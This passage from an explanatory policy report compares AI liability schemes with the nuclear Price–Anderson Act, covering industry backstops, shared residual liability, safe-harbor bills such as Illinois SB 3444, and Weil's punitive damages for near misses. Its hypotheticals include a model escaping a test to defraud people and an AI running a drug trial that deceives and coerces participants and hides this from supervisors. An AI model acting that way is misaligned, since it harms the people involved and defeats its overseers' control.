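CSIS wants Congress to prepare this plan now but adopt it in stages. A national database of AI incidents would come first, because setting sensible thresholds for each layer requires loss data. The law would also have to specify in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. Otherwise the courts would have to decide. For example, the drug company Merck and its insurers went to court over whether a war exclusion applied to $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack, and settled only in 2024.

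CSIS takes its figures from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout now works. CSIS says the report envisages about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But in the report's text, $500 million and $13 billion are the sizes of the two layers of nuclear cover, and a note under the AI diagram says its proportions are illustrative. The figures are therefore a rough sketch, not based on any estimate of AI losses. Trout and colleagues do think private markets could just about handle catastrophes in the low tens of billions, and that governments would have to provide most of the money for anything larger.

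Both papers describe the government as the third payer under Price–Anderson. That description is out of date for large reactors, since nobody has to pay for damage above the cap unless Congress acts. A guaranteed federal layer for AI would be more generous than today's nuclear law and closer to the 1957 version.

Trout and colleagues contrast the nuclear law with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, a federal backstop that Congress created in 2002. In a footnote they call the program "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They don't explain further, but they probably call it a subsidy because the government charges insurers nothing in advance for its share of the risk, although it can recover money after an attack through surcharges on policyholders. Under Price–Anderson, reactor owners fund the second layer, and Trout and colleagues report that the government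 has made a modest profit. CSIS accepts the distinction and prefers the nuclear model. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* instead presents the terrorism law as an "incredibly valuable tool" that Congress could adapt to AI.

The government's profit is weak evidence that the nuclear scheme contains no subsidy, because a government that collects fees and never faces a large accident profits even if the fees were far too low for the risk. CSIS makes a similar mistake when it writes that an AI backstop that never pays out "would cost nothing". Heyes's reply to Zycher, that protection has value before any loss, also applies here.

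A backstop that charges too little would therefore repeat the hidden subsidy, and the right charge would be hard to determine. Suppose the government covers a $100 billion layer that any catastrophe would use up. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000, the expected cost is $100 million a year. If the chance is one in 50, it is $2 billion. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, so an industry with political influence could argue for the lower one. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can let companies keep their profits while the public bears the losses.

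Trout has tried to answer this objection. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he proposed that the government charge AI companies according to their risk and spend the money on safety research. In his 2025 article, he suggests using prediction markets to help set the charge, but concedes that they need considerable work and that a poorly designed backstop would create "severe moral hazard".

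AI also lacks several features that made the nuclear scheme workable. The United States has fewer than a hundred power reactors, all at known sites under one federal regulator, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. AI also changes faster than reactors. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so records of past losses soon go out of date.

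Causation is also harder to establish. When an AI agent does damage, its developer may blame the customer's settings while the customer blames the model. To find out who is right, investigators might have to rerun the same instructions on the original model and study detailed logs, if anyone kept them. Exclusive liability would spare victims this dispute, though they would still have to prove that AI caused the harm. But it could make business users less careful, unless the developer could recover money from those at fault.

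The lack of a strong AI regulator may matter most. The Supreme Court relied partly on federal licensing when it dismissed the fear that the nuclear liability cap would weaken safety. The first comprehensive federal framework for AI was still a discussion draft in Congress in mid-2026.

Many of the people behind these designs have a commercial interest in them. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, and *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports that some industry figures think AIUC's warnings may be overstated. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that its early investors include Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic. AIUC's report has 37 authors, including employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover. Others work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which a backstop would protect,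 although not every author endorses every claim. Trout states that he finished his earlier research before joining AIUC. The CSIS paper received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private inspectors for AI, and recommends such inspectors.

### Would insurers make AI safer?

Trout and CSIS both expect insurers to make their customers more careful, but Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt it. They concluded in a 2025 study that cyber insurance had largely failed to improve security. As CSIS summarizes their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, and their security requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced. Insurers also arguably helped finance attackers by reimbursing ransom payments. Schwarcz and Wolff also think insurers would struggle to judge the risk of individual AI companies.

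Trout replies that an insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks basic protections, even if it can't price the risk precisely. Cyber insurers have done this with customers who don't use multi-factor authentication. He adds that even crude premiums based on a company's size would rise as its activity grew. He also notes that cyber insurance has stayed profitable through major attacks. Claims came to only 32.4 percent of premiums in 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. But that profitability doesn't answer Schwarcz and Wolff, because insurers can profit from a dangerous industry by charging everyone enough.

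The nuclear evidence supports Trout somewhat better, because the insurers' ratings of reactor sites correlate with the NRC's reports. Insurers can apparently tell safer plants from less safe ones, though that doesn't show they made any plant safer. The insurers also had a monopoly and only a small number of similar sites to inspect. Trout wants a single specialized insurer for AI partly to recreate those conditions. Schwarcz and Wolff would instead have regulators require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form, which CSIS also supports.

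### Shared residual liability

The AI industry could also pool its losses without a cap. Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that a company that causes a catastrophe pay as much as it can and that the other leading AI companies pay the rest. American states already use a similar system for insurance companies, in which the surviving insurers cover the obligations of one that fails. Each AI company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

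Suppose a company does $200 billion of damage and can pay only $50 billion. If three other companies must cover the remaining $150 billion in shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, they owe $75 billion, $45 billion and $30 billion, and the victims are fully compensated. If the law instead capped each company's contribution at $5 billion, as the nuclear law caps each reactor's, the three would pay $15 billion in total, leaving $135 billion of the damage uncompensated.

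The company at fault would have little reason to rely on the others' payments, because it would lose everything first. Friedman would allow exceptions where a bankruptcy might do wider harm, for instance if the company was close to a major safety breakthrough. In those cases, the others' payments could be loans. Because each company could have to pay for its rivals' mistakes, it would have a reason to monitor them, share safety tools and agree on outside audits. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that the companies could cooperate.

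The formula is a weak point because computing power, model size and revenue measure a company's size better than its caution. A large, cautious company could owe more than a small, reckless one. A $75 billion bill for a competitor's accident might bankrupt a company that had done nothing wrong. The damage from some catastrophes would exceed the wealth of the whole industry. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

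Bankruptcy would therefore still leave some losses with the public, but only after the industry had paid what it could. The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law, as Friedman acknowledges. The other companies owe nothing until a court has found the first one liable, so a law that shielded AI developers from lawsuits would stop the scheme from working.

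## AI liability shields and safe harbors of 2025 and 2026, and their critics

Several proposals since 2025 would have protected AI developers more fully than a liability cap does. A liability shield bars some lawsuits, so the company pays nothing for the harm at issue. A safe harbor is a shield or legal defense that a company earns by meeting conditions, such as passing an audit or publishing a safety report.

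### Ball's safe harbor and California's SB 813

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a safe harbor for developers of the most advanced models. Dean Ball was then a fellow at several policy institutes and at Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed private inspectors. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards. A developer that chose to join one of these bodies would be audited every year and, in return, be immune from tort claims (civil claims for injury or property damage) over other people's misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer.

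A reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developer would lose this immunity. Developers would also remain liable for their own accidents, for instance if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. If a private body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its license, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Ball meant this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body. But the commission might hesitate to use a penalty that also hurts developers that followed the rules. A variant of the plan would limit the immunity to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

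California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney wrote and Fathom sponsored, began in spring 2025 as a broader version of this idea. Certification would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis, noted that this would also protect businesses that used a certified product. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in the certified self-driving system it uses, puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Fathom hoped to become an inspector, and the committee also warned that inspectors competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards.

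In April 2025, McNerney replaced the immunity with a rebuttable presumption: a court would assume that a certified developer had taken due care unless the plaintiff produced evidence to the contrary. By January 2026 he had dropped the presumption too. TechNet, an industry group that had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

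Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. California must set up a system for designating expert auditors by 2028, but no company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that meets the state's recognized standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the enacted text on the legislative tracking page GovBuddy, *SB 813* (2026). A developer can cite a good audit as evidence of care, but victims can still sue and win. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, had argued that courts could already weigh a company's compliance with good standards in this way.

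### The RISE Act and Illinois SB 3444

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act (Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise). It would shield AI developers from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client and an error in the product causes harm. In return, developers would have to publish technical documentation of how their models work and what they are designed to do. The shield would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. An injured patient could still sue the doctor, so compensation would come mainly from professionals and their malpractice insurers. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

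Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, deals with much larger harms. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. Their developers would not be liable for "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

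To qualify for the shield, a developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its risk assessments at release, though it may redact trade secrets. The bill sets no minimum level of safety and requires no outside audit. Because the duty to follow the protocol applies "prior to the release", a developer that later stopped monitoring its model might keep the shield. A developer need not publish either document for a new model if it foresees no material difference from one it has already evaluated. A developer loses the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, where recklessly roughly means knowingly ignoring a serious risk.

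The threshold means that a developer can owe less for causing more damage. If its carelessness led to $900 million of property damage and no injuries, it could owe the full amount under ordinary negligence law. If the damage came to $1.1 billion, it would owe nothing. Under the Price–Anderson Act, by contrast, a larger accident never reduces what the nuclear industry owes.

The bill protects only developers, so victims could still sue whoever misused the model or a business that deployed it. But a terrorist group that caused $10 billion in damage is unlikely to pay for it, and the bill creates no fund for victims. Most would have to rely on their own insurance or on public aid.

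### Support and opposition in Illinois

OpenAI backed the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified that inconsistent state rules could create friction without making AI much safer, and that state laws should lead toward a federal system. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. These arguments support uniform safety rules more than immunity, since a national law that held developers fully liable would be just as uniform.

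Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). This slightly overstates the bill's protection, because reckless developers would remain liable. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require safety and child-protection plans and incident reports, and would make developers liable for some harms to children.

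Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. She thought it would be very hard to prove that a developer caused harm intentionally. But a plaintiff would need to prove only recklessness, and a developer's own risk assessments might show that it knew of the danger. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with lawmakers on stricter liability bills, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because, in his view, it would give developers nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. Weil's objection is more damaging, since a company could meet the bill's conditions by accurately describing poor safety practices.

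Cunningham himself wrote in April 2026 that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's status page, *SB3444* (2026). This usually happens to Illinois bills that miss a deadline.

By then OpenAI was supporting a stricter bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed Illinois SB 315, which requires large developers to follow a published safety framework and hire independent auditors every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according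 to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Victims can't sue for a breach of SB 315 itself, but this doesn't shield developers from ordinary negligence claims. Unlike the bill OpenAI had backed earlier, which offered immunity in exchange for published reports, SB 315 offers developers no immunity for complying.

### What the companies asked for in Washington

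On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee to be wary of AI leaders' calls for a liability exemption. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," he said. The following week he told CNBC that AI companies had warned of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

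In an essay published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to slow down together. He wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). The waiver would let the companies discuss safety without breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. People harmed by AI could still claim damages.

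Bessent also feared that the waiver would let a few companies shape public policy. That is a fair concern about an antitrust exemption, but it has little to do with immunity from damages. His complaint about a liability shield better fits OpenAI, which supported SB 3444. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't currently think an antitrust waiver was necessary.

In November the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, advised federal agencies to offer a narrower protection, limiting regulatory liability for twelve months for companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents. This account comes from Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software company's news item that relies on an unnamed official's description of a closed-door meeting. Regulatory liability means penalties and other action by agencies,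 so a company that reported a break-in might avoid a fine, but its customers could still sue for their losses.

### How SB 3444 compares with the nuclear law

SB 3444 is the closest of these proposals to Price–Anderson, because both laws deal with catastrophes.

| Feature | Price–Anderson, large reactors | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault standard | Close to strict liability after a severe release | Intent or recklessness |
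| Compulsory insurance | $500 million per site | None |
| Industry pool | About $15 billion, collected after an accident | None |
| Licensing | Federal license required | None; the developer publishes safety documents |
| Compensation | Up to about $16.3 billion, then a review by Congress | Nothing from a shielded developer |

SB 3444 would make claims harder and provide no money to pay them. By contrast, the Price–Anderson Act, which the Supreme Court accepted in 1978, capped liability in exchange for easier claims and an assured fund.

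The shield would also be worth more to a company than a cap of the nuclear size. Its yearly value is roughly

*p* × *q* × *L*

where *p* is the yearly chance of a critical harm, *q* the chance that a court would otherwise have found the developer negligent but not reckless, and *L* the damages it could have paid. Suppose *p* is one in 1,000, *q* is one in two and *L* is $20 billion. The shield saves the developer $10 million a year on average. A $16 billion cap would save it only $2 million, because it would still owe the first $16 billion. These inputs are invented, but the shield is always worth at least as much as the cap. Like the nuclear cap, it would be an implicit subsidy.

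Few critics of these shields mention Price–Anderson. Lior, Anthropic, the California committee and Bessent all argue for liability without mentioning it. PPC Land compares SB 3444 with the nuclear law but treats the nuclear law as tougher. It also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who recommends compulsory insurance so that insurers would try to work out the risks.

Weil is the main critic who cites the Price–Anderson Act, and he began doing so before the current bills. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he responded to three researchers who had suggested the Act as a model for AI. He argued that regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make highly capable AI safe, so a liability cap would remove an incentive that regulation can't replace. He repeated the point to Politico in April 2026, saying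 that government cover for extreme AI risks without nuclear-style regulation would amount to giving up on reducing them.

He is drawing a contrast with today's nuclear industry. In 1957 Congress had very little experience with commercial reactors, so the Act, too, began as a cap on a poorly understood risk. But reactors needed a federal license from the start, and the United States still has no equivalent for AI models.

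### The case for safe harbors

Ball mainly argues that AI resembles electricity or the telephone network. A person defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, and nobody would expect an electricity supplier to pay for crimes committed with electricity. Because intelligence plays a part in everything people do, almost any misuse of it might count as foreseeable. He imagines a world of apes where someone finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence. If anyone selling the water had to pay for everything the drinkers later did with their intelligence, nobody could afford to sell it.

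This is a strong argument against making developers pay for every misuse, but negligence law doesn't do that. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a victim must generally show that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. A developer that did all the standard testing would probably not be liable if a criminal bypassed its safeguards. Ball acknowledges that many of the older industries he cites are among the most heavily regulated in America.

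Ball's argument about predictability is stronger. Under current law, judges and juries without technical training may set the first real safety standards for AI, in whatever cases reach them. Plaintiffs also tend to sue the richest company available. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on an Anthropic model. If Manus did harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target even if the startup was mostly to blame. Only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

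Lawmakers could make the law predictable without removing liability. Weil wants legislatures to set the rules in advance, and argues that strict liability is easier to apply than negligence because courts don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a technical field. The vaccine comparison also supports a different policy from Ball's, because the vaccine program pays injured people without an ordinary lawsuit, while his safe harbor would take away their claim against the developer without replacing it.

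Safe harbors could also reward companies for proving that they are safe. TechNet's complaint about missing incentives suggests that few companies may volunteer for an audit unless it brings some legal benefit. The California committee thought the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward. A rebuttable presumption would offer companies more, while leaving victims a way to win. Immunity is harder to justify because it makes the inspector's judgment nearly final, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups told lawmakers that the AI auditing industry is "virtually non-existent".

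Another argument for liability shields is that AI brings benefits to society that developers can't charge for, so full liability would lead to too little development. Weil accepts that such benefits may exist but would pay for them directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. He calls letting developers pass their risks to others a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy". The formula above supports this view, because it shows that the shield is worth most to the developer most likely to cause a catastrophe through carelessness. A prize for a useful medical model would not favor careless developers in this way.

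### Weil's alternative: punitive damages for near misses

Even without the shields, bankruptcy would spare a developer from paying for damage beyond its means. Weil therefore wants courts to make developers pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation for the actual harm.

In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying such a system also carried a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

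0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000, and the total bill would be $2.01 billion.

SB 3444 could block much of this case. If all 100 injuries were serious and the system's conduct was criminal, the harm would reach the bill's threshold. A developer that met the bill's conditions and had not been reckless would then owe neither the compensation nor the punitive damages.

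Current law is also an obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil expects plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. Judges are also reluctant, on due process grounds, to approve punitive awards many times larger than the compensation, and here the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil notes that some precedents allow high ratios, and he believes state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement.

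Estimating the risk would be harder still. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 percent would award $200 million in punitive damages, while one that put it at 2 percent would award $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates with less information, because a jury decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way. That is true, but a regulator can revise a rule as evidence comes in, while a $20 billion verdict based on one guess might bankrupt a company.

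The method also depends on near misses being common. If only one in ten equally dangerous deployments led to a lawsuit, a $2 billion award would cost developers an average of $200 million per deployment, a tenth of the risk they created. Weil says punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there were ten. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would produce no near misses. If near misses prove rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new drugs.

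Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that increase with their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy the insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy its model. Since the largest known AI policy covers only about $300 million, developers would now have to meet such a rule mostly with investors' money, which would be hardest for smaller developers.
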